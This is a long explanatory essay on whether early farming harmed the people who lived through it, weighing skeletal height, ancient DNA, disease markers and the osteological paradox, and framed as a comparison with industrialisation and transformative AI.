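# Transformative transitions that hurt the generations who lived through them: early farming, industrialisation and AI

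## The claim that progress can harm those who live through it

A transformative transition is a change in how a society produces things that is large enough to alter how most people live. Two clear cases are farming, which people took up in several parts of the world from about 10,000 BC, and industrialisation, which began in Britain in the eighteenth century. Both led to far richer societies in the long run. Some scholars hold that both also left ordinary people worse off for a time, and that in the case of farming this lasted for thousands of years. The question now is whether the same could happen with transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as farming or industrialisation did.

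Early farming is the standard example. Before it, everyone lived as foragers, by hunting, fishing and gathering. The Neolithic is the period when people in a region first lived mainly by farming, and it brought permanent villages and much larger populations. The claim that it harmed those who lived through it combines three statements:

- typical people became worse off, even if a few gained;
- the loss lasted for many generations;
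- people born much later gained a great deal.

The claim that a transition harmed people and the claim that the harm lasted need separate evidence, and it is possible to accept the first and reject the second. Jared Diamond (1987), in *The Worst Mistake In The History Of The Human Race*, wrote of farming that "an elite became better off but most people became worse off", and thought the damage had never ended. *Nutrition and Health in Human Evolution*, a medical review, also reports harm to health and survival, but describes the other consequences of farming as positive in both the medium and long term.

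### When and how farming began

According to *Let's go fishing* (Ahedo, Zurro and colleagues, 2021), people domesticated plants or animals independently in at least eleven regions, and the earliest cereals with domestic traits date to about 12,000 to 11,000 years ago.

Domestication was slow. Wild wheat and barley scatter their seed when it ripens, while domestic plants hold it until someone threshes them. According to Ahedo and colleagues, seed retention took up to 2,000 to 4,000 years to become fixed in wheat, barley and rice, and thousands more years could pass before people lived mainly on crops. For rice in China, *New evidence for rice harvesting in the early Neolithic Lower Yangtze River* puts the process at almost five thousand years, although simulations suggest that harvesting with sickles could have completed it in two centuries. Early growers probably did not always sow seed from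 the late harvests, where plants that held their seed were most common, or keep their plots away from wild stands.

*Developmental plasticity under human management shaped cereal evolution prior to domestication* (Whitlam, Flohr and colleagues, 2026) finds the same slow pace in plant remains from two early villages in southern Jordan. Before about 8700 BC, the barley and emmer wheat at both villages were still wild in form. By 7500 to 7000 BC, the cereals at one of them, el-Hemmeh, held their seed. Some of the early barley already had large grains, which archaeologists had often taken as a sign of tilled fields, but the larger grains tended to come from plants that had received more water.

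At 25 years to a generation, 2,000 to 4,000 years is 80 to 160 generations, so few people in the original centres can have experienced a switch from one way of life to another. Many societies also stayed in between. A quarter of the 1,290 recorded societies that Ahedo and colleagues analysed had mixed economies.

Farming spread from its centres by imitation and by migration. In *Out-of-Anatolia*, Koptekin, Aydoğan and colleagues (2025) found evidence of both in ancient DNA from what is now Turkey. Around 7700 BC, a settled community in the southwest had some Neolithic practices. A person who lived there had purely local ancestry, so the practices had probably arrived without migrants. From about 7000 BC, newcomers from the east and descendants of local foragers mixed in new farming villages. Farmers from this region then moved into Europe, where they mixed less with the people they met.

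LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025) simulated the spread of farming across Europe in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*. Farming advanced at about one kilometre a year, so it took about 3,000 years to cross 3,000 kilometres. To match the ancestry of 618 Neolithic Europeans, the simulation needed fewer than one farmer in a thousand to convert a forager to farming in any year.

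This affects what we can learn from comparing skeletons. Where foragers copied their neighbours, the bones from before and after farming come from one population that changed its way of life. But if farmers moved in, the earlier and later bones come largely from different populations, and the foragers may have been harmed by losing their land.

### What bones and houses can record

Nobody in the Neolithic wrote down how life felt, so researchers use physical remains to estimate welfare, and each type of remains reflects only part of it.

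The most common measure is adult height, which researchers usually estimate from leg bones. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) explains that severe or prolonged hunger and disease in childhood delay growth and can leave the adult smaller. Holden Karnofsky, in *Was life better in hunter-gatherer times?*, adds that height is practical to use because it means the same thing in every culture and, on average, rises fairly reliably as societies grow richer. But height mostly reflects childhood conditions, so hardship in adulthood hardly affects it. It also depends on genes, which complicates comparisons wherever migrants replaced the earlier population.

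Bones and teeth also show signs of specific health problems. Diamond lists enamel defects from childhood malnutrition, scars from anaemia, tuberculosis and leprosy, and spinal damage probably caused by hard labour. An infection that kills within days usually leaves no mark on the skeleton.

Researchers can estimate life expectancy from ages at death if they have enough skeletons from one place, but the results are uncertain. Karnofsky found archaeological estimates of prehistoric life expectancy close to 20 years, while a study of recent foragers arrived at about 35, similar to Sweden in the eighteenth century. That study suggests that the archaeological figures contain errors. Life expectancy also leaves out living conditions, so a slave and a free farmer who both die at forty count the same.

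House size is a proxy for material wealth, and the gap between large and small houses is a proxy for inequality. These proxies work poorly for foragers who move often and build little that lasts. A floor plan also doesn't show whether the occupants feared a raid or were free to leave.

Happiness is the largest gap in the evidence. *Hunter-gatherer happiness*, a short follow-up by Karnofsky, discusses a 2020 survey of 145 Hadza, foragers in Tanzania. They averaged 5.83 on a seven-point scale, higher than every other society in the comparison. Karnofsky doubts that the finding would survive more research, since it comes from one study of one society, whose members may have understood the questions differently. Even if it did, it would be only indirect evidence about 10,000 BC, because it describes foragers living today, after long contact with farmers.

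### From plain progress to "worst mistake"

Doubts about farming are older than the skeletal evidence. In *Discourse on Inequality, No 2*, Rousseau wrote that the founder of civil society was the first man who enclosed a piece of ground, called it his own and found people willing to believe him.

Archaeologists long took a more optimistic view. V. Gordon Childe, who introduced the term "Neolithic Revolution", saw farming as part of human progress. According to Ahedo and colleagues, the traditional account assumed that the advantages of farming were obvious and that people lacked only the knowledge. The population growth that followed farming seemed to fit this account. Researchers at first attributed the growth to better health, according to a review quoted in Khan's *Grain, disease, and innovation*.

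In 1984 the anthropologists Mark Cohen and George Armelagos published *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture*, a collection of more than 20 studies of health during the transition to farming. Most contributors found more signs of disease and anaemia among farmers. Overall, the book concluded that the quality of life had declined, and probably its length too. It also included a still-valid caution that comparing foragers with farmers lumps together new foods, settled life, crowding, population growth and political change, any of which could have caused the harm.

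The book was controversial when it came out, but EarthSky, a science news outlet, reports that the link between farming and declining health soon became widely accepted. Later research has supported the general pattern but found more variation. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* describes the decline in height as largely confirmed, with occasional exceptions. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* gives more weight to the exceptions and describes a varied picture, with only modest differences between foragers and farmers in many regions.

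Diamond, then a professor at UCLA's medical school, brought the argument to a wide audience in the magazine *Discover*. He argued against what he called the "progressivist" view, which holds that even asking why foragers took up farming is silly. His main evidence was a fall in height in Greece and Turkey and about 800 skeletons excavated at Dickson Mounds in Illinois, where people turned to intensive maize farming around AD 1150. Compared with the foragers before them, the farmers had nearly 50% more enamel defects, four times as much iron-deficiency anaemia and three times as many bone lesions from infection. Armelagos, who had studied the site, estimated that life expectancy at birth fell from 26 years before the change to 19 after it.

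These differences are large, but they come from one place, some ten thousand years after farming began in southwest Asia. Diamond's claim that foragers work less hard than farmers has not held up well either. He drew that conclusion after writing that one group of Kalahari foragers spent only 12 to 19 hours a week obtaining food. Karnofsky quotes a later textbook, *The Lifeways of Hunter-Gatherers*, which explains that this figure covers only time spent out in the bush. Including cooking, tool-making, childcare and carrying water and firewood, the same people worked well over 40 hours a week.

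The essay still has firm supporters. An article in The Conversation called farming the biggest blunder in human history three decades later. Critics have objected more to the essay's verdict than to its skeletal evidence. *Agriculture was a mistake* (2016) criticises Diamond for never defining "mistake", and its subtitle points out that seven billion people would not exist without farming. Equitable Growth's *Agriculture the Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race?* accepts that inequality and domination grew, but doubts that foragers suffered less murder, rape and kidnapping, and takes no position on whether the change was good or bad overall.

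### Karnofsky's verdict and his doubts

Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, tried to place farming in a longer history. In *Has Life Gotten Better?*, the first post in a series, he asked what a chart of average quality of life would look like if it went back to the first humans. Most charts of human progress begin in 1700 or later. Karnofsky counted six that start earlier among the 73 charts in Steven Pinker's book *Enlightenment Now*.

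He thinks life became noticeably worse with farming, showed no clear trend for thousands of years, and improved rapidly after the Industrial Revolution, to a level above that of the foragers. He is "certainly not confident" about the effect of farming. He presents his chart as a guess, based mostly on income per head. Because he thinks most people before farming lived in mobile, fairly equal bands, he gave that period a bonus equivalent to multiplying income by four. He calls the size of the bonus somewhat arbitrary, so the dip in the chart reflects his judgement and isn't additional evidence that farming made life worse.

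Karnofsky gives his evidence in a later post, *Did life get better during the pre-industrial era?*, and it differs from Diamond's. He sees little change in height or child deaths between foragers and later farming societies. He relies instead on differences in social order. Settled societies had permanent leaders and often slaves, and he estimates that their rate of violent death was perhaps double that of mobile foragers. He found no clear benefit for the average person to offset these harms.

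Much then depends on how many foragers had lived in mobile, equal bands. Karnofsky found no systematic count, so he assumes 75%, the midpoint of a range from 50% to 100%. He also assumes that all population growth after 10,000 BC took place in farming societies. With about 4 million people in 10,000 BC and 10 million by 7000 BC, the mobile share falls from 75% to roughly 30% even if no foragers change their way of life. In this calculation, the average drops because many more people are born into harsher societies, even if no individual's life gets worse. Karnofsky accepts that some foragers did become farmers.

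He is specific about what would change his mind:

- If the very low estimates of prehistoric life expectancy proved right, health may have improved slowly through most of history, and he might return to a story of steady progress.
- If settled, unequal societies were already common among foragers, farming changed less than he thinks.
- If good data showed that foragers were happier than people today, he could conclude that technology has done more harm than good overall.
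- Better figures on slavery and discrimination could alter the picture in either direction.

Many such surprises are possible. His summary of the years from 10,000 BC to 1800 covers sixteen aspects of life, and he marks eight as unknown, including mental health, friendship and the treatment of children.

### What a verdict on farming has to specify

Whether a transition harmed people depends on which people are meant. Foragers who took up farming, foragers who lost their land to farmers, and people who were born only because farming could feed them were in different positions. Average well-being across everyone alive can also fall without any particular person becoming worse off.

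The claim also needs a baseline for comparison, either life before the change or life as it would have gone without it. The choice matters even for Diamond's own example. He thought the people at Dickson Mounds took up maize because they had to feed a growing population. If so, their health might have declined without maize too, and comparing them with their healthier ancestors could overstate the harm farming did.

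The loss period of a transition is the time during which typical people are worse off than they would have been without it. For farming, the end of this period is hard to date because Karnofsky found almost no usable data between the first farmers and about AD 1300. Its beginning is also uncertain. Diamond believed that early farmers had plenty to eat until population caught up with the food supply. If he was right, the loss fell on their descendants, who had never lived as foragers.

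## What skeletons show about height

For decades, researchers relied on bones alone to compare the heights of foragers and early farmers. Ancient DNA now lets them estimate how far genes explain a person's height, and the loss of height attributable to farming itself looks smaller and less certain than it did.

### How a hard childhood shortens an adult

A child's body needs energy to keep its organs working, move, fight infection and grow. When energy runs short, Macintosh and colleagues explain, the body diverts it from growth to more essential functions. Children who are both underfed and ill are especially likely to fall behind in growth, because infection increases the energy they need while they are getting too little from food. Heavy physical work on too little food can have a similar effect.

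Children can make up lost growth if conditions improve, either by growing faster than usual for a while or by growing until a later age. A single bad winter may therefore not affect adult height. But long bones lengthen only at the growth plates, layers of cartilage near their ends that turn to bone as adolescence finishes, so anyone who hasn't caught up by then stays short.

Among people who moved from developing to industrialised countries, clear differences in height have appeared within one generation, which is far too fast for genetic change to be the cause.

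### From thigh bone to height

Researchers usually estimate height from the femur, or thigh bone. Macintosh and colleagues first checked that the growth plates had fused, so that they measured only adults. They then measured the greatest length of the femur to the nearest half millimetre, averaged the left and right sides where both survived, and put the result into an equation of this form:

height = a + b × femur length

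The values of a and b come from a reference group of skeletons. Macintosh and colleagues used equations based on 501 European skeletons dating from the Mesolithic, the last period of foraging in Europe, to modern times. In typical equations, each extra centimetre of femur adds two to three centimetres to the estimated height. If the femur is missing, researchers can use the shin bone instead, but they need separate equations for northern and southern Europeans because their leg proportions differ.

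The choice of equation affects the estimated height. An older equation gave an average of 176.6 cm for men at Vlasac, a Mesolithic site in Serbia, slightly taller than the estimate by Macintosh and colleagues. A change in height within one study is therefore more reliable than a comparison between studies. All of these averages also leave out children who died, and may be biased by who received a burial that lasted.

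### Shorter farmers in Europe

Studies of bones alone often found large falls in height. Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, cite earlier work in which farmers were about 10 cm shorter than the foragers before them in western Europe and the eastern Mediterranean. A 2011 review by Mummert, Armelagos and two colleagues, *Stature and robusticity during the agricultural transition*, is the usual reference for the claim that height fell in many parts of the world. Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions*, accept that researchers have found such falls in many places, but object that many studies treat the move to farming as sudden.

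Macintosh and colleagues measured 407 adults from central and southeast Europe who lived between about 7100 BC and AD 850. Marciniak and colleagues compiled data on 167 adults from across Europe, including foragers from as early as 38,000 years ago. In both studies, women and men were shortest in the Neolithic, although in one, Iron Age men were almost as short. The table gives average heights in centimetres.

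| Period | Men, Macintosh and colleagues | Women, Macintosh and colleagues | Men, Marciniak and colleagues | Women, Marciniak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foragers | 171.2 | 157.5 | 168.6 | 157.3 |
| Neolithic | 163.4 | 152.0 | 164.5 | 151.0 |
| Copper Age | – | – | 165.5 | 154.8 |
| Bronze Age | 164.6 | 154.4 | 167.3 | 155.6 |
| Iron Age | 163.5 | 152.8 | 165.8 | 158.2 |
| Early medieval | 166.6 | 158.5 | – | – |

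In Macintosh and colleagues' sample, men's average height fell by almost 8 cm and women's by about 5.5 cm. Women's height then recovered over some 6,000 years, but men's never did, and the small gains men made after the Neolithic could have been due to chance.

This fall is hard to interpret because all the foragers came from Vlasac and Lepenski Vir, two settlements three kilometres apart in the Iron Gates gorge of the Danube. They were partly settled, ate a lot of fish and seem to have been bigger than foragers in western Europe. Most of the farmers lived hundreds of kilometres away, in what are now Germany, Czechia, Slovakia and Hungary. Macintosh and colleagues point out that an earlier study, with foragers from Germany, Britain, France, Spain and Crimea, found a similar drop, so the unusual group of foragers probably doesn't explain all of it.

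Central Europe's first farmers descended mostly from Anatolian migrants, so much of the apparent shrinking could also have come from one population replacing a genetically taller one.

### What a polygenic score adds

A polygenic score is a prediction of a trait from many genetic variants added together. To build one for height, geneticists compare the DNA and heights of a very large number of living people, and estimate how much taller or shorter the carriers of each variant are. Most variants make a difference of only a millimetre or two. The score of an ancient person is then the sum

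score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

where x is the number of copies of a variant that the person carried and β is its estimated effect.

Marciniak and colleagues had both DNA and leg bones for each of their 167 people. They fitted a line that predicts height from sex and polygenic score:

height = a + b × score + c × sex + residual

The residual is the difference between a person's height and the height the line predicts. It should include the effects of childhood food and disease, measurement error, and any genetic effects the score misses. If farmers had been shorter only because of the variants in the score, their average residual would have been about the same as the foragers'.

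Neolithic people were shorter relative to their score than foragers were. They averaged 1.87 cm below the line, while foragers averaged 1.96 cm above it, a gap of 3.82 cm before rounding. If the groups didn't really differ, chance would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time. Height relative to the score then rose in each later period, to 1.95 cm above the Neolithic level in the Copper Age, 2.70 cm in the Bronze Age and 3.27 cm in the Iron Age, although the Iron Age figure is based on seven people.

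The 3.82 cm figure only compares farmers with foragers, because the line describes the average person in this sample, and many of those people may have had hard childhoods. It doesn't measure how tall either group would have grown on a good diet. Journalists and other writers often go too far by describing it as the amount by which farmers fell short of their genetic potential.

A bigger difficulty is that the score accounted for only about 8% of the variation in height, while inherited differences account for roughly 80% in many populations today. If foragers and farmers differed in genes that the score misses, that difference would remain in the residual and look like an effect of poor childhood conditions.

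Marciniak and colleagues tested for this by adding four measures of each person's overall ancestry to the model. The gap between foragers and farmers shrank to 2.82 cm, and chance would now produce a gap that large 12% of the time. The gap between Neolithic and later people fell from 2.21 cm to 0.38 cm. They consider this an overcorrection, because ancestry and the polygenic score partly measure the same thing, but they advise caution about their main result.

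Herders from the steppe north of the Black Sea spread into Europe from about 3000 BC and may have brought more genetic variants for tallness. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* links today's difference in height between northern and southern Europe to the amount of steppe ancestry. The arrival of taller people may therefore explain part of the apparent recovery in height after early farming.

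### A larger sample finds a smaller loss

*Genetic contributions to variation in human stature in prehistoric Europe* (Cox, Ruff and colleagues, 2019) compared 1,159 skeletons with the DNA of 1,071 people. The bones and the DNA mostly came from different individuals, so the study could compare only group averages. Mesolithic and Neolithic Europeans had similar average heights and similar average polygenic scores for height.

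Samantha Cox and Iain Mathieson, who worked on that study, returned to the question with a larger team and with bones and DNA from the same people. *Effects of ancestry, agriculture, and lactase persistence* (Micó Pérez, Oliart Caravatti and colleagues, 2025) reports on the femurs of 659 individuals from western Eurasia, almost four times as many as Marciniak and colleagues had. (The figure of 568 that sometimes appears comes from the preprint.) Neolithic people were only modestly shorter than the Mesolithic people before them, and genes explained at least part of the difference. The team presents this as a challenge to the idea that height fell systematically with farming.

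A commentary in the same journal, *Human evolution* (Rubio Araúna, 2025), attributes the reduction "mainly" to changes in ancestry. The study's own summary is more cautious and allows that worse childhoods may also have contributed.

The two teams had the same kind of data but reached very different conclusions, partly because of the size and make-up of their forager samples. Marciniak and colleagues had only 23 foragers, so a few unusually tall people could noticeably move the average. Eight of the 23 lived in the Upper Palaeolithic, more than 12,000 years ago. Europeans had already become slightly shorter by the Mesolithic, so including these eight raises the baseline. The 2025 study made its comparison with Mesolithic groups.

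Ancestry is harder to account for. In much of Europe, people with mostly forager ancestry foraged and people with mostly Anatolian ancestry farmed, so it is difficult to separate the effects of ancestry from those of farming. A statistical model that ignores ancestry can attribute genetic differences in height to farming, while one that adjusts for ancestry may also remove real effects of farming.

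The scores are also unreliable for comparing populations. Suppose a modern study includes people from two regions, and those in one region are taller because they ate better as children. Any variant more common in that region will then seem to add a little height. Each error is tiny, but the errors point in the same direction, and a score adds up thousands of them.

*Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification* found that the differences between European populations shrank dramatically, and the order of the populations changed, when the effect estimates came from a more uniform British sample instead of an older collection of studies.

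It is unclear whether foragers or farmers were genetically taller. In 2017, *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* reported that European foragers were genetically tall and that genetic height dropped sharply with farming. But in *Socio-cultural practices may have affected sex differences in stature*, Cox, Nicklisch and colleagues found with one method that western European foragers had the lowest genetic height scores of any group. They then used genetic effects estimated by comparing siblings, who share a family background, so regional differences should matter much less. With one way of building the score from these estimates, the foragers scored highest.

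Part of the fall in height was genetic if foragers carried more variants for tallness than farmers did, but if they carried fewer, farming harmed growth more than the difference in height indicates. The 2025 study deserves more weight on the raw difference in height because its sample is much larger. It is still unclear how much of that difference came from childhood conditions.

### Declines that began before farming

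Farming's effect on height is easier to isolate in places where one population gradually took up farming than in most of Europe, because ancestry changed less. Stock and colleagues collected height estimates for 3,507 skeletons from 366 sites in seven regions and arranged them by date instead of sorting them into foragers and farmers. In the combined data, people became shorter from the last Ice Age onward, and in most regions the decline began before farming did. Average height was lowest between about 6000 and 4000 BC and then rose.

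The regions differed considerably:

- In the Levant, where southwest Asian farming began, men became shorter between about 18,000 and 7000 BC, and height was then stable until about 1000 BC. Women's height changed little.
- In China, height stayed much the same after people domesticated millet and rice, except for a fall among women after about 1000 BC.
- In southern Europe, height fell between about 8000 and 4000 BC and then levelled off.
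- In central Europe it rose from about 6000 BC, and in northern Europe from about 5000 BC.
- In South Asia it fell throughout the last 10,000 years, although people there came to depend on crops only after about 2000 BC.
- The Nile Valley showed no clear trend.

The Levant and China count against the view that farming always stunted people. Both had largely continuous populations and a long period in which people both farmed and foraged. The Levant is a weaker counterexample than it first appears, because men there were already getting shorter before farming and continued to do so in its first centuries, so farming may have prolonged the decline. Stock and colleagues also acknowledge that the oldest skeletons in the combined curve come mostly from Europe and southwest Asia, so part of the trend may reflect a change in which regions the skeletons come from.

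*Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* uses 361 height estimates from Italy and the islands around it, covering the last 30,000 years. People there gradually became shorter for many thousands of years, and the decline steepened around 7000 BC, about 900 years before farming arrived. Height reached its lowest point around 4500 BC, some 1,600 years after the first farmers, and then recovered.

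If foragers were already becoming shorter as the climate, their prey or their numbers changed, their descendants might have been shorter even without farming. Comparing farmers with the tall foragers of the Ice Age would then exaggerate the harm farming did. But heights in Italy fell more sharply than the slow earlier trend alone would have led us to expect, and they kept falling long after farming arrived.

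Parkinson's *Fifteen thousand years of bioarchaeological data* (2026) extends this work to all of Europe. Its full title mentions "life history trade-offs", the idea that early farmers' bodies put less energy into growth and more into other functions, such as having children. In a letter responding to the study, *D-termining factors influencing phenotypic evolution in prehistoric Europe*, Uzoigwe (2026) writes that body size fell most in southern Europe. This matches the regional pattern in Stock and colleagues.

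Uzoigwe proposes that a shortage of vitamin D was part of the cause. Bones need vitamin D to grow, farmers' food contained much less of it than foragers' food, and the first farmers' darker skin made less of it from sunlight. But southern Europe has the most sun, so a simple shortage should have done the least damage there. Uzoigwe replies that cold favours larger bodies in the north, which would hide the effect. He offers no new measurements but suggests comparing body size with local sunlight, which researchers could do with existing data.

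Later skeletons show that height can fall for reasons unrelated to the start of farming. A team led from the University of Tübingen gathered 18,457 height estimates from Europe and Asia, covering 5000 BC to AD 1900. According to idw's press release on the study, *Stature reveals trends from 7,000 years of economic history* (2026), the average height of Chinese women fell from 157 cm to 148 cm over this period, and that of men in southeast Asia fell from 178 cm to just over 160 cm. In Europe and most other regions, height declined from the early Middle Ages until the late nineteenth century.

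The figures for Chinese women are hard to reconcile with the stability that Stock and colleagues found. *Ancient Human Height Didn't Track Technology* (Anthropology & Primatology, 2026) notes that the Tübingen team had 4,938 observations from China, compared with 570 from before 1800 in the earlier study, so the decline is probably real. Most of it came thousands of years after people in China began to farm.

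### Milk and growth in the north

Northern Europeans became taller while many other farmers did not, and milk may be one reason. Crops from southwest Asia grew poorly in the north, and herding was more important there. During childhood, most people stop producing lactase, an enzyme that breaks down the sugar in milk. People with a genetic variant called the lactase persistence allele keep producing it, so they can drink fresh milk as adults without trouble.

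Stock and colleagues' Lactase Growth Hypothesis is that fresh milk gave people extra energy and a growth factor that helped their bones lengthen. Making cheese or yogurt breaks down this growth factor. *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans* even suggests that milk "turbo-charged" growth in places where farming had harmed it.

The timing fits only loosely. People in central Europe began to get taller around 6000 BC, but the allele spread in northern Europe between about 4000 BC and the first century BC, with strong selection only after about 1000 BC. People without the allele could have eaten cheese and yogurt, but those foods contain less of the growth factor than milk does. Stock and colleagues also had no DNA from most of their skeletons, so they couldn't separate the effect of milk from that of migration.

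Micó Pérez and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Among their ancient individuals, the lactase persistence allele raised height by 0.20 standard deviations. This would be a little over one centimetre if heights varied as much as in the sample of Marciniak and colleagues, where the standard deviation was about 6.5 cm within each sex. The allele is not associated with height today, probably because milk helped children who were short of food or often ill but makes little difference to those who have enough to eat.

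If so, many early farmers must have grown up shorter than they could have been, because extra milk could not otherwise have made people taller. The same would have been true of later farmers, since the allele was rare in the Neolithic and became common only afterwards.

### Women who were shorter than their genes predict

Average heights can hide differences between girls and boys. Cox, Nicklisch and colleagues studied these differences among European farmers who lived between about 6000 and 4000 BC. They had information on 1,535 people, according to Scimex's *Environmental stress rather than genetics influenced height differences in early Neolithic people*, though few individuals had every type of data. The most informative comparison is between central European farmers who lived north and south of the 50th parallel. The two groups shared a culture and had similar ancestry and polygenic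 scores.

Men's femurs were about the same length in the north and the south, but women's were 2 cm shorter in the north, which corresponds to roughly 4 to 6 cm of height. Men's femurs were 13% longer than women's in the north, 9% longer in the south and 5% longer around the Mediterranean. Polygenic scores did not differ between men and women in any region.

Life was harder in the north for everyone. More than half of the people there had defects in their tooth enamel, a sign of hunger or illness in childhood, compared with about a fifth in the south. Boys and girls had these defects equally often. But women with the defects had shorter femurs than women without them, while men showed no such difference.

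Cox and colleagues conclude that northern communities probably favoured boys when food or care was scarce, which helped them recover from bad periods. This would be especially striking because many researchers think hardship normally affects boys' growth more than girls'.

The conclusion depends on ruling out other causes, because there is no direct record of how parents treated their children. Chemical traces of diet in the bones did not show that women's diets were worse relative to men's in the north than in the south. The difference between men and women in the effect of enamel defects also fell just short of statistical significance, and only 55 individuals had both a measured femur and a polygenic score. Unequal treatment remains the best available explanation, but it isn't proven.

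Other skeletons are consistent with this. In the study by Macintosh and colleagues, early farming women in central Europe ate less animal protein, had worse teeth and died younger than men. In Italy, women's height took longer to recover than men's. However, Macintosh and colleagues found the largest gap in body size among the Iron Gates foragers, where men weighed 28% more than women. Farming may have continued an existing disadvantage for girls, which may have been worst where crops were least reliable.

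### How much height people lost, for how long and where

The studies support a loss of a few centimetres in Europe. Bones in the two samples tabulated above show falls of 4 to 8 cm, but part of this comes from migration and unusually tall foragers. In the smaller DNA study, adjusting for genes lowers the estimate to between 3 and 4 cm, and also adjusting for ancestry lowers it to less than 3 cm. The largest DNA study describes the difference as modest before removing any genetic part. An environmental loss of 1 to 3 cm seems the most reasonable estimate, though the data do not rule out zero.

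Heights within each group varied far more than this. Even if the full 3.82 cm loss was real, about three in ten Neolithic people would have been taller, relative to their polygenic score, than the average forager. A loss of this size could still matter for welfare, because hunger and illness that lowered average height by two centimetres would have been much worse for some children than for others.

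The length of the loss varied by region. In Italy, people were still getting shorter 1,600 years, or more than 60 generations, after farming arrived. In central Europe, women's average height did not match that of the Iron Gates foragers until the early Middle Ages. These dates are only a rough guide to how long the loss lasted. Steppe migrants made later Europeans taller for reasons unrelated to better childhoods, and nobody knows how height would have changed among people who kept foraging.

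The change in height also varied by region. The best evidence for a marked fall around the arrival of farming comes from southern Europe. In South Asia the decline started long before people relied on crops, in China height seems not to have fallen at first, and in northern Europe it rose. Nearly all the combined evidence from bones and DNA comes from Europe and its neighbours. Researchers therefore cannot yet say how much of any change in height was genetic in the other places where people invented farming, including the Americas and New Guinea.

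## Disease, violence and length of life

Hunger and illness both slow a child's growth, so researchers can't tell them apart from height alone. Some marks on bones and teeth have fewer possible causes, and researchers can now recover the DNA of germs from ancient teeth. This evidence suggests that infections became more common after farming began, but much of the increase seems to have come long after the first farmers.

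### How settled life made people ill

Most of the causes were present at Çatalhöyük, a farming settlement in central Turkey occupied from about 7100 to 5950 BC. Larsen, Knüsel and colleagues (2019), in *Bioarchaeology of Neolithic Çatalhöyük Reveals Fundamental Transitions in Health, Mobility, and Lifestyle*, put its peak population at 3,500 to 8,000. The residents kept their floors fairly clear and often replastered them, but close study of the floors and walls revealed a good deal of human and animal faeces. Latrines, rubbish heaps and animal pens were near the houses. The soil also contained the eggs of parasites, which sheep often carry.

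Foragers leave their waste behind when they move camp. Their groups are also too small and scattered for most infections to keep circulating, whereas a town of several thousand always has new people who can catch them.

Diet caused other problems. People at Çatalhöyük ate much of their grain as bread and porridge, and bacteria in the mouth turn the starch in these foods into acid that dissolves teeth. Farmers' diets also tend to be low in iron (Rogers 2021, *Health during the Neolithic*), which can lead to anaemia, as can hookworm, a gut parasite that causes blood loss and to which settled, crowded people are more exposed.

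These conditions leave different marks:

- Enamel defects are grooves or pits that form when hunger or illness interrupts the growth of a child's teeth. Enamel doesn't heal, so they remain in adult teeth.
- Porous bone in the eye sockets or on top of the skull is usually a sign of anaemia in childhood.
- Cavities suggest a starchy or sugary diet.
- A layer of new bone, often on the shin, is usually a reaction to a local bacterial infection, for example after a cut.

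Even slow infections often leave no mark on the skeleton. Tuberculosis damages bone in only 3 to 5% of cases, according to Bahmad, Ghssein and colleagues (2026) in *Paleopathology Meets Public Health*.

### Rates before and after farming

One of the most direct comparisons comes from the southern Levant, where farmers followed the Natufians, foragers who lived there from about 10,500 to 8300 BC. Vered Eshed and colleagues examined about 200 skeletons from each period. *Changes in disease/trauma during the Neolithic transition in the Levant* (Dienekes, 2010) reports that signs of inflammation rose from 1% to 4.4%, but this is an increase from only two cases to nine. Disease of all kinds in the bones below the skull was almost as common before farming (10%) as after it (11.2%).

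Gum disease became less common. Eshed, Gopher and Hershkovitz (2005), in *Tooth wear and dental pathology at the advent of agriculture*, found a rate of 36.4% among the Natufians and 19% among the farmers. But the Natufians had already begun to settle down, so comparing them with farmers may miss any harm that came from settling rather than from farming.

The change was larger in the Nile Basin. *Stress indicators in past Mesopotamian populations from the Hamrin Basin* cites research in which the frequency of enamel defects rose from about 40% to 70% when farming began. In a Nubian population from around 1600 BC, the rate was again about 40%.

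Early farming communities also differed greatly from one another. Almost everyone at Çatalhöyük had enamel defects in their canine teeth, but *Regional differences in health, diet and weaning patterns* reports rates of 12 to 17% among the first farmers of central Europe. Rates of porous skull bone varied widely among the same central European groups, and the rate at one site, Stuttgart-Mühlhausen, was 80%.

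Counts like these also leave out severity. According to *3D enamel profilometry reveals faster growth but similar stress severity*, the defects at Çatalhöyük were milder than those of Upper Palaeolithic foragers or medieval people. Adults there were about as tall as other Neolithic people, and children grew much like well-nourished children today.

Tooth decay fits the standard account better, though it also varied between sites. Rates at Çatalhöyük were about 10 to 13%. At Çayönü, an earlier village in southeast Turkey, fewer than 5% of the surviving teeth had cavities, according to *Food and social complexity at Çayönü Tepesi, southeastern Anatolia*. But people there had lost many teeth during life and worn down others on gritty food, so the true rate was probably higher.

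Some signs of illness became common only long after farming began. In China's Yellow River valley, 0 to 25% of adults had porous eye sockets at sites from about 7000 to 3000 BC. *Osteoarchaeological Studies of Human Systemic Stress of Early Urbanization in Late Shang* reports rates of up to 50% over the next thousand years, and 44 to 56% under the dynasties that followed, as populations became denser and societies more complex.

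At Çatalhöyük, by contrast, the share of people with new bone from infection fell from 33% in the early period to 26% in the middle period and 19% in the late period. The settlement was most crowded in the middle period, so crowding alone can't explain the pattern. Larsen and colleagues suggest that animal pens and refuse already made the early settlement unhealthy, and that infections declined later as people moved away.

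### Why more lesions can mean better health

In *The Osteological Paradox* (1992), the anthropologist James Wood and colleagues questioned whether more marks on skeletons mean a sicker population. Bone takes time to react to disease, so someone who dies quickly leaves a skeleton that looks healthy, while someone who survives may carry a mark for decades.

Imagine two villages, A and B, each with 100 children. In both, 60 catch a serious illness, but the children in village B are better fed and more of them survive.

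| | Village A | Village B |
|---|---|---|
| Never seriously ill | 40 | 40 |
| Ill, and die before bone reacts | 40 | 15 |
| Ill, and survive with a lasting mark | 20 | 45 |
| Skeletons with a mark, once everyone has died | 20% | 45% |

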